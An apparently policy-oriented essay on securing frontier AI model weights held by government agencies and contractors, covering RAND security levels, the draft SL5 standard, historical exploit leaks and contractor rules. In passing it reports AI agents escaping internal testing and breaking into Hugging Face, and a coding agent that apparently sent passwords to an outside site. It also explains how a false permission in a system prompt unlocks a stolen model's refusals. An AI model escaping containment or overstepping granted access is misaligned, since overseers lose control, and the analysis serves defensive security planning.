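Suppose an agency holds ordinary weights and gives its analysts wider permissions through instructions. If someone copies the weights, the agency can cancel every permission the same day, but that will not affect the stolen copy.

The thief loads the weights onto other chips and runs them with ordinary model-serving software, without the agency's classifiers and account checks, which were not in the file. The thief also writes the system prompt and can state in it that the user is a cleared weapons inspector. The model can't check whether this is true.

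Permissions granted in a model's instructions therefore restrain users only while the authorized holder controls the weights. After a theft, whoever runs the weights also writes the instructions, and the main remaining restraint is any safety training the model has had.

### A model trained to relax when told of a permission

The line between permissions and weights is less clear for a model trained to take permissions into account. A developer could train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents by default but answer them when the system prompt states that the user is an authorised analyst. To the agency, this looks like a context permission, because deleting the statement ends it. But the trained behaviour is in the weights, so someone who steals them only needs to put the statement in the system prompt to get answers.

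The developer could replace the sentence with a long secret code, which would help if the weights leaked without the code. But the agency's software has to send the code with its requests, so an administrator or intruder who can copy the weights may be able to copy the code too. The thief might also bring out the same behaviour by training the model further. A cryptographically signed permission would be harder to forge, but a separate program would have to check it, and the thief could run the weights without that program. Hardware that binds the weights to a particular machine might prevent this.

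When assessing the risk from theft, such a model's weights count as partly loosened, whatever the contract calls them. Ordinary models probably already behave this way to some degree, since they respond to information about the user in their instructions. An agency that wants to know what a thief would get should therefore measure how often the model refuses under the most permissive instructions anyone could write, not just under the agency's own.

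### The form of the premise that survives

Whoever runs the model can withdraw a permission, for as long as they control every copy. For a hosted model, that is the developer. For a copy on a classified network, it is the agency or its contractor. Once a copy leaves their control, no one can reliably end its use, although an owner may occasionally recover a stolen copy before it spreads.

In this form, the premise supports keeping the number of custodians small. It doesn't show that an agency should hold ordinary weights rather than loosened ones, because a stolen copy of either is equally hard to recall. That choice depends mostly on how much more harm a thief would do with a loosened copy.

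Context permissions have one modest advantage over loosened weights even if nothing is ever stolen. An agency can revoke a context permission by editing a setting on the systems it runs. To withdraw loosened weights, it has to replace them everywhere and then account for every copy it made, including the backups.

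## How well model weights can be protected

The third premise of the proliferation argument is that governments and contractors cannot reliably secure the weights they hold. To judge that, we need to know what good protection requires and whether anyone, including the developers, has achieved it. If frontier developers can't stop a determined state from stealing their models' weights, a government agency could lose its copy without being unusually careless.

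### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The usual terms for discussing weight security come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, ranging from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to bribing employees, tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-ins. The researchers looked for a real case of each. Where they found none, they generally kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented on it expected it to emerge, or if several said they knew of unpublicised cases.

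Strong defenses against one attack vector don't make up for weak defenses against another. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. One of the 38 vectors is finding a less secure copy of the same data, and every agency or contractor that takes custody of a model creates another copy.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defined a security level to stop each class. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up about protecting research know-how, uses the same five classes.

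| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit, outside security reviews |
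| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but more access | Access only through restricted software, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
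| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how often states can mount the attacks each level covers. The top states can each run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. A foreign intelligence service could therefore use an SL4 operation to try to steal an agency's copy of a model without making the theft a national priority.

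The levels are expert judgements. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but agreed less as the attackers got stronger. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A holder that has every measure on the SL4 list has followed these experts' recommendations, but this doesn't show that it can stop a state agency.

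RAND wrote mainly for developers, but it also considered models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, as Los Alamos does with o3. In 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements. It is labelled a preliminary draft, version 0.1. The contributors it acknowledges include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but their contributions do not commit the companies to anything.

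The group wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that an organisation has to start years ahead, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting. It adapts a catalogue of security controls that the US standards agency, NIST, maintains for high-security organisations, and draws on ten families from it:

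- access control
- configuration management, which covers what software may run
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management, here meaning a programme against insider threats
- personnel security
- acquisition of systems and services
- supply chain risk management
- protection of systems and communications
- integrity of systems and information

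The design places the weights in a single-site enclave within a larger air-gapped network. The enclave runs only code that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may program interactively inside it, so researchers never have free access to the weights. Most experiments run outside the enclave, in the wider network.

The buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors, which prevent anyone from following a colleague in. They leave phones and other wireless devices outside. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, because a well-equipped spy can sometimes recover information from them.

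Staff fall into five tiers of sensitivity. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, including at least one top-tier custodian, must also approve any operation on the weights. Everyone completes a background disclosure modelled on the US government's clearance form. The organisation also interviews staff in the two highest tiers and their referees, and rescreens top-tier staff every 13 months.

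Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Private employers can check only the records the law lets them see, and some American states restrict how closely companies may monitor their workers. The draft leaves open whether a company can vet people well enough without the government's involvement, and whether its own security chief can credibly certify its buildings, a job that an outside accreditor does in the government's system.

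### Waiting for better chips

Protections built into chips may take the longest to put in place. Encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running. On an ordinary server, an administrator or intruder with full control of the host computer may then be able to read them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the host computer can't read, and it can prove to an outside party that it is genuine and running approved software. A developer could in principle send a decryption key only to chips that pass this check. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the next big step for weight security, though the technology was not ready for production use.

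Hardware protection for model weights on AI chips was still incomplete in 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor for some of this protection, whereas SL5 requires the AI chip to enforce it alone. Commercial chips also aren't designed to withstand physical attacks, which is tolerable in a guarded data centre but much less so in a military laptop or vehicle that an enemy might capture. Manufacturers must add such features before they send a chip's design to the factory, so a customer who asks for them later has to wait for another generation.

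Other specialists agree that this work remains to be done. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements by importance. A national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that several of their recommendations could expand its market. Their examples are red-teaming, audits, standards and public-private partnerships, so this conflict of interest probably affects the hardware rankings less.

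### Why a large file is harder to steal

A frontier model's weights are far larger than the text its users need to export, and a defender can exploit this difference in size.

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An intruder could send it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in about 2.2 hours, finishing in one evening after the staff went home. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take a little over nine days.

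An organisation can install a device at the edge of the enclave that physically cannot send data faster than a chosen rate. This is a central requirement of the SL5 draft. The limit holds even if nobody notices the theft, and an intruder with an administrator's password can't raise it, because the hardware sets it.

It is harder to decide how low the limit should be. Nine days may not deter a patient intruder, since RAND reports that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A limit of about 250 kilobits per second would stretch the theft of our one-terabyte file to a year. A user who receives 400 characters of text per second, which is faster than anyone can read, takes up about 3.2 kilobits per second, so the connection could serve about 80 such users at once. That might suit a team of weapons analysts, but it would be far too slow for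 a public service, or for an agency that wants to move images and large amounts of software.

This trade-off probably explains much of a dispute that RAND records. Some of its experts thought limits on outgoing data were an extremely useful defence that would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. Thiergart and colleagues agree with the first group on the principle but don't give a figure. They suggest ways to work within a tight limit, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

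Limiting outbound bandwidth gives less protection when the file is smaller. A thief who compresses the weights from one byte each to half a byte halves the transfer time. A 20-gigabyte model, small enough to fit on a laptop, would take about four and a half hours to send over a 10-megabit-per-second connection.

A developer can sometimes store the changes that make a model refuse less in an even smaller file called an adapter, a small set of added weights kept apart from the original ones. A one-gigabyte adapter would take about 13 minutes to copy out over the same connection. It is useless without the model it was made for, but a thief who already had that model's ordinary weights would need nothing else. An agency that relies on this kind of limit should set it by the smallest file worth stealing.

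### Drives, and people who can carry them

Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from copying the weights onto a portable drive. A pocket-sized drive that writes a gigabyte per second can copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes.

A secure site cannot simply ban drives either. The tighter the limit on the network, the more an organisation has to move large files by hand, and the SL5 draft requires encrypted physical media for any transfer out of an enclave that exceeds the limit. The o3 weights arrived at Los Alamos in locked briefcases for much the same reason. Encryption protects the model if someone steals a drive without the key, but not from a person trusted with both, which is why the draft so strongly emphasises vetting, escorts and approval by two people.

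Defenders also try to catch a theft in progress. They monitor how much data leaves and where it goes, look for information hidden in innocent-looking files, plant decoys that no legitimate user would open, and pay outside teams to attempt a theft. These methods are well established in ordinary computer security, but much less is known about attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing part of a model from its answers. RAND's experts mostly agreed that they were very uncertain how feasible such attacks are and how well the proposed defences work.

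### What developers promised in 2025

Many developers describe their security plans in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the promises in these frameworks are voluntary.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), by Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, criticizes two of the frameworks. Google DeepMind planned to apply only SL2 to models that led to a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". By RAND's definitions, SL2 stops opportunistic hackers but is not meant to stop crime syndicates, insiders or states. On Nevo's reading, OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measure or benchmark, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

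In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing the weights, and its measures included preliminary limits on outgoing data. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

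For models that could contribute to mass casualties, none of the three companies promised in 2025 to keep the weights from a state that made stealing them a priority. Anthropic's commitment explicitly excluded threats from its most trusted insiders, and SL2 excludes insiders by definition. The 2025 texts show what the companies were willing to be held to, but they are an imperfect guide to security today, because a company's actual defences may be better than its promises and companies often rewrite these documents.

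Nevo attributes the low ambition to incentives. A developer that loses its weights bears only part of the harm, and one that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind them. These incentives apply less to a government agency, which has no competitors to keep up with and is responsible for national security as a whole. But an agency's contractors have much the same incentives as the developers.

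### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. A year and a half earlier, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The cases were Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral that appeared online in January 2024.

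The two findings are compatible, because no one is known to have broken into either developer. The Mistral model, like LLaMA, apparently leaked through an outside recipient. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors because the resulting model can mimic the original, but distillation requires only access to the original model's outputs and doesn't give the attacker its weights.

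*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) reports that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was running on its own systems escaped internal testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Thiergart and colleagues regard a model that might try to copy itself out as a kind of insider. Many of their defences against states would also hinder such a model, but they left measures designed for this threat to a later version. An agency that lets AI agents work inside its classified network will also need those measures.

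The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An agency that discovered a theft could well classify it. Estimates of the chance of theft have to rely mostly on attackers' capabilities and the quality of the defences, because the history is too short and too secret to calculate a rate from.

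### Classified facilities compared with company data centres

A classified facility already has several things that a company trying to reach SL5 would have to build. Its network is separate from the internet, and it has shielded rooms, guards and strict rules about devices. Its staff hold clearances based on government investigations that a private employer can't reproduce. An executive order also requires organisations that handle classified information to run insider-threat programmes. Government bodies and their contractors can also get NSA-certified encryption equipment that meets a higher standard than commercial equipment.

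Model weights are probably safer from an outside hacker at a weapons laboratory than at a developer that sells the model to the public. A laboratory with a few hundred cleared users could keep its copy on an isolated network and accept a tight limit on outgoing data. The developer has to keep the weights on machines that answer millions of requests from the internet, and RAND did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf methods.

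Classified status alone does not bring a facility to SL5. RAND's benchmark for that level includes protection equivalent to the rules for top secret material, along with many other measures. Thiergart and colleagues intend to build their complete standard on top of the requirements for Impact Level 6, the level for secret data, so the rules that secret clouds must meet today are roughly the starting point for SL5. They also think the intelligence community's building rules may need updating for AI data centres.

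Some of the weaknesses come from the isolation itself. Staff have to bring in software updates by hand and get them approved, so known flaws can stay unpatched for longer. Staff also routinely carry drives across the boundary, and limits on network traffic don't apply to data on a drive. An air gap makes remote attack harder but not impossible. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its attack vectors, and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme is a famous example.

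Isolation also keeps out the developer's staff, who know the model best. A developer's security team can look for suspicious activity around its own copy, but in the deployments described in the Anthropic litigation, the company could not see or access the running model. The agency and its cloud contractor have to monitor it instead, and they may have little experience of what normal use of a frontier model looks like.

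The strongest protections for model weights depend on the newest chips, which the intelligence agencies were short of in 2026. Older chips may lack confidential computing, and without it anyone with full control of the host can read the weights.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people, perhaps a few dozen at most, are authorised to access them. Others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or impractical. A classified deployment can involve administrators from an agency, a cloud company and a prime contractor, each with its own backups and maintenance staff. All these people may hold clearances, but a clearance is a judgement about a person's past, and cleared insiders at intelligence agencies have caused some of the worst leaks on record.

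In a 2025 essay, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The essay proposes small government prototypes, followed by full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the data centres and operate them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Until such facilities exist, neither a developer nor an agency can credibly promise to withstand the strongest attackers, so in practice the options can only be compared by how much risk each carries.

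Even a well-run agency adds to the risk of theft, because its copy usually exists alongside the developer's rather than replacing it. Suppose that thieves have a 3% chance of stealing the developer's copy in a given year and a 1% chance of stealing the agency's. If the two risks are independent, the agency's copy raises the chance that at least one copy is stolen from 3% to just under 4%. If only the agency's copy has loosened safeguards, the entire 1% risk of such a copy being stolen exists because the agency holds one.

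## Leaks from government agencies and their contractors

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed, so the closest evidence on how well governments protect dangerous files comes from leaks of hacking tools. Intelligence agencies build or buy exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. Like a weights file, an exploit takes skilled people a long time to make, works for whoever holds it, and can be stolen by copying it without removing the original. The NSA, the CIA and an American defence contractor have each lost control of a collection of exploits.

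### The NSA's exploits and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted hacking tools online and offered to auction more. The NSA never confirmed that the tools were its own, but they matched details in documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, and Microsoft's president later said publicly that the tools had come from the agency.

Staff of the NSA's hacking unit and some contractors had access to such tools. Investigators have never publicly established who took the ones that the Shadow Brokers leaked, but they found two insiders who had taken large amounts of secret material home. Harold Martin, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, had hoarded documents for about 20 years, and agents seized some 50 terabytes of data from him. Nghia Pho, a developer in the hacking unit, kept classified files at home for about five years. Both went to prison, but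 prosecutors charged neither with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

The public learned of the loss when the group that had the files began posting them. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so someone may have held them for about three years by then.

The worst harm came after April 2017, when the group published EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, and England's health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June Russian military intelligence used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack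 on Ukraine that spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate.

### The CIA's Vault 7

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing, under the name Vault 7, thousands of documents about the CIA's hacking tools. The documents came from Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the unit that wrote the tools. After he fell out with a colleague, his managers took away his administrator rights, but he kept a way into the system. In April 2016 he used it to copy the unit's backups, then sent them to WikiLeaks.

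The agency did not notice the theft for almost a year, until WikiLeaks announced the leak. An internal CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, explains why. Users of the network shared administrator passwords, nobody effectively controlled removable drives, and the system did not monitor what users did. The reviewers could estimate only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They wrote that if the thief had quietly given the data to a foreign state, the CIA might still not have known.

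Prosecutors said the leak cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars and damaged its ability to collect intelligence. Cisco learned from the documents of a flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches and had to fix it. But WikiLeaks held back much of the working code, and no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed. In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse material.

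Schulte's case is probably the most relevant to model weights, because he took the data from an isolated network inside the CIA. The air gap did not stop an insider who knew the system and where its backups were.

### The Trenchant exploits sold to a Russian broker

The third loss was at Trenchant, a unit of the large American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and then for one of the firms that became Trenchant, according to Lawfare. Over three years he stole at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

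Williams had full access to the company's secure networks and carried the material out on a portable drive, TechCrunch reported, citing court documents. He sold it to Operation Zero, a Russian firm that resells exploits. CyberScoop reports that the buyer said it served several customers, including the Russian government. Prosecutors said he received $1.3 million in cryptocurrency for tools that could reach millions of devices, including iPhones and Android phones, according to Dataconomy.

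Trenchant was slow to identify Williams as the thief. According to TechCrunch, the company learned in late 2024 that an unauthorised broker had one of its products, and it put Williams in charge of the investigation. It fired a researcher in early 2025. Williams pleaded guilty that October. He was sentenced to 87 months in prison and ordered to forfeit his house, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its founder on the day he was sentenced.

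Williams admitted causing his employer an estimated $35 million in losses, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). The harm to others is much harder to judge. The Justice Department has not specified which exploits he sold, so outsiders can't match them to particular attacks. Even after convicting him, the government has not said that it recovered the tools, and it's hard to see how it could be sure that it had.

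Williams and Schulte both had, or had recently had, the access their jobs required. Neither needed to defeat the outer defences, so better firewalls would have made little difference. Rules requiring two people to approve every copy, like those in the draft SL5 standard, might have stopped Schulte. They would be less likely to stop a general manager, who could choose or pressure the second person.

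### How far weights resemble exploits

An exploit is usually small enough to send by email, so a limit on outgoing data protects model weights far better than it protects exploits. Someone can get around that limit by carrying the weights out on a drive. By the CIA's upper estimate, Schulte stole as much data as 34 copies of a one-terabyte model would contain. The lower estimate is equivalent to several copies of a model small enough for a laptop.

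Weights also seem easier to protect than exploits in one respect, because an agency can use them without sending them to anyone. An agency has to send an exploit to its target, and a target that notices may be able to copy it. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese hacking group was using versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and thought the group might have rebuilt them from traffic it captured during an American attack. An agency that uses a model to write code or analyse documents sends out only the results. Its analysts don't need a copy of the weights either, whereas Schulte needed access to source code to do his job. A well-designed deployment could therefore let thousands of people use a model while allowing only a handful to copy it.

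The comparison is less reassuring after a theft. A software company that learns of a stolen exploit can patch the flaw, which protects every customer who installs the patch from that exploit, but an AI developer can't patch a copy of the weights on a thief's computer. Defenders can fix some of the weaknesses that the thief might use the model to find, but they would have to fix each one separately, without knowing what the thief had asked the model.

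Patching is an advantage, but a smaller one than it sounds, since WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released the patch. In November 2026, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* that hackers tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service were stealing messages and passwords from vulnerable phones, sometimes without the owner clicking anything. Criminals do the same with tools of similar quality. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) traced an operation that buys online ads and attacks iPhones running vulnerable versions of Apple's software when their owners tap on the ads. They linked more than 480 advertising domains to it between May and November. These campaigns are evidence of how long exploits stay useful, but they don't show where Williams's tools went.

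The theft of a model may also be harder to notice. The NSA and CIA losses became known because someone published the files, and Trenchant had a clue when a broker was found to have its product. If a foreign intelligence service ran a stolen model on its own chips, the owner would have no such clue.

All three precedents are also discovered losses, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many similar collections stayed safe. The cases show that well-funded agencies and cleared contractors have lost valuable files in several ways, but not how often this happens.

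### Intrusions and allegations in 2026

These leaks are between one and ten years old, and the agencies say they have improved their security. More recent incidents give some idea of how well those improvements work, although none is known to have exposed model weights.

Hackers entered Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, in early 2026. The Air Force uses it for logistics, maintenance records, weapons tracking and personnel data. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported that the breach could endanger a great deal of tactical, personnel and logistics data. A day later, *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (Associated Press, 2026) cited a person familiar with the incident who called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems. That account comes from one anonymous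 source, and the White House's security councils are still investigating.

How long the intrusion went unnoticed may matter more than the dispute over its severity. *Hackers reportedly infiltrated the Air Force's cloud systems* (Holt, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the intrusion was discovered during upgrade work within the month before the story broke in late November. If both dates are right, the breach went unnoticed for most of a year. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file in far less time, even over a slow connection. But a classified network holding frontier weights should have much tighter limits than an unclassified logistics platform, so the incident is weak evidence of how such a network would perform.

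Hackers also got into an unclassified CIA system and the FBI's national law enforcement database, the Associated Press noted.

A contractor's employee may have opened another route for leaks without intending to steal anything. In October 2026 Vittoria Elliott reported for WIRED, citing sources, that an Accenture contractor had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the allegation. The contractor gave the agent their login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, which gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent ran for two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that the US standards agency had flagged as high risk.

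Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds sensitive but unclassified information. Federal contractors must report security incidents within 72 hours, but WIRED's sources said that Accenture at first did not report this one. Accenture told WIRED that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit, but didn't say who had carried it out. The defence department declined to comment.

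The allegation does not involve classified data or model weights. The agent used a hosted model, so Claude's weights would not have needed to be on the Pentagon's network. If the account is accurate, though, the outside website received the kind of administrator's password that a thief would need to copy weights from a server. A trusted person would also have weakened a network's defences for convenience, which background checks are not designed to predict.

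Unauthorised users also reached a frontier model, Anthropic's restricted Mythos, through a third-party contractor, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). The summary describes use of the model and does not mention anyone copying its weights.

Defence suppliers are at risk from capable attackers as well as careless staff. In *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to sort through stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Such tools make it easier to attack many small contractors at once.

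### Spying on AI laboratories

Foreign spies also target AI companies, and may target them more than agencies and contractors. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that government agencies would always have secrets that foreign spies want, but that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because resources went to counterterrorism after 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports their testimony and adds that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it.

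The witnesses described a threat and asked for more resources to counter it. The article reports no theft of weights from a laboratory or an agency.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, gave the same committee written testimony at a later hearing, titled *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He describes a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan in which China uses a frontier model stolen from an American laboratory to help disable US forces. The closest real theft he cites is by Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about AI. Those pages could help a rival build or run models, but Feith does not say they included any weights.

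If spies concentrate on the laboratories, the developer's copy may be in more danger than an agency's. That weakens any claim that governments are the least secure holders, but their copies still pose a risk. Feith himself asks the laboratories to protect weights held by cloud providers, contractors and trusted partners, because a spy who fails at the laboratory can try those holders next.

He also contrasts today's open, commercial laboratories with the Manhattan Project, but Soviet spies penetrated that project. Its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, which now holds a copy of o3, was a guarded government site, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist cleared to work there, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

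### The risk from several holders

One well-run site might keep its copy safe for many years, but the chance that at least one site fails grows with the number of sites. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance of losing its copy in any year and that losses are independent. The chance of at least one loss across n sites over t years is then 1 − 0.98^(n × t).

| Sites holding a copy | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Chance over five years |
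|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |

If each of ten sites independently has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, over one year and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, over five. The number of sites could grow quickly if each classified network and each supplier's cloud has a separate copy. If every site holds the same model, a thief can get all of it from a single site. The calculation is the same whether or not the model is helpful-only.

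The risks at real sites are correlated. One contractor may run several sites, and sites may use the same cloud software, chips or vetting process. Suppose a single contractor serves all ten sites and has a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes every copy, while each site has a further 1% chance of a separate loss. Each site's total risk is still about 2%. The chance of at least one loss in a year is now 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%, and over five years it is about 42%.

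Shared failures therefore make the simple calculation overestimate the chance of losing at least one copy, as long as each site's own risk stays the same. That risk may rise, however, because attackers have reason to work harder to find a flaw in software that ten sites use than in software that only one uses. A shared failure is also worse when the sites hold different models, because it can expose all of them at once. Williams took at least eight components from one company, and Schulte's backups contained much of what his unit had built.

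Sites also differ in security, which an average doesn't show. If nine sites each have a 1% yearly risk and the tenth has an 11% risk, the average is still 2% and the chance of at least one loss is about 19%. Removing the copy from the tenth site would cut that chance to less than 9%, while removing one from any other site would only cut it to about 18%. An agency deciding who may hold weights would therefore gain most from identifying its least secure site. The Trenchant case suggests that this is hard to do from the outside, since the US government and its allies were relying on a company whose general manager was the thief.

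## Security rules for contractors that hold AI models

The Trenchant case suggests that an agency cannot easily judge a contractor's security from the outside. But an agency can require checks. The US defence department designed its scheme for such checks, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), to protect documents. In December 2025 Congress told the department to write security rules for AI, including for model weights. These rules are supposed to extend CMMC, but the department suspended much of CMMC seven months later.

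### What CMMC checks

CMMC covers two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is material that a company receives from the government or produces for it under a contract, and that is not intended for the public. Controlled unclassified information is more sensitive material, such as engineering drawings of a weapon, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Classified information has its own rules, so CMMC does not govern copies of models on classified networks.

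The Department of War makes the right level a condition of winning a contract, and the requirements also reach subcontractors who handle the information.

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110, from a NIST publication | The company itself every three years, with a yearly affirmation; outside assessors for some contracts until the suspension |
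| 3 | The controlled information most attractive to advanced attackers | The Level 2 list plus extra defences | Government assessors, until the suspension |

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the scheme's second phase, which was due to make outside assessments much more common from 10 November. Contracts can now require only self-assessments, and officials must remove any demand for a third-party or Level 3 assessment from existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The department still plans some government-led assessments, which it will choose itself. An official therefore can't use CMMC to demand an independent inspection before placing a model with a contractor.

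A standing contract clause still obliges companies to meet the 110 requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to Echelon Cyber, a security vendor. But the suspension removes most of the independent evidence that companies comply. Self-assessment is weak evidence about insiders. In an extreme example, the thief at Trenchant led the investigation into his own theft.

### Why a scheme for documents fits weights poorly

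Many of the 110 requirements would help protect model weights from theft. These requirements include multi-factor login, control of removable drives and monitoring of traffic at the edge of the network.

Whether CMMC applies to a weights file depends on where the file came from. A developer trains a commercial model at its own expense and for its own customers, so the weights are probably neither information the government provided nor information generated for it. CMMC would not cover them, however dangerous a theft would be. If a contractor retrains the model for the department, the new weights look more like something "generated for the Government under a contract", and at least the 15 basic requirements should apply. If the retraining used controlled documents, there is a case for requiring Level 2. These rules would protect some weights with loosened safeguards better than ordinary ones,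 but only by accident, since a version retrained to write better logistics reports would get the same protection as one retrained to answer questions about nerve agents.

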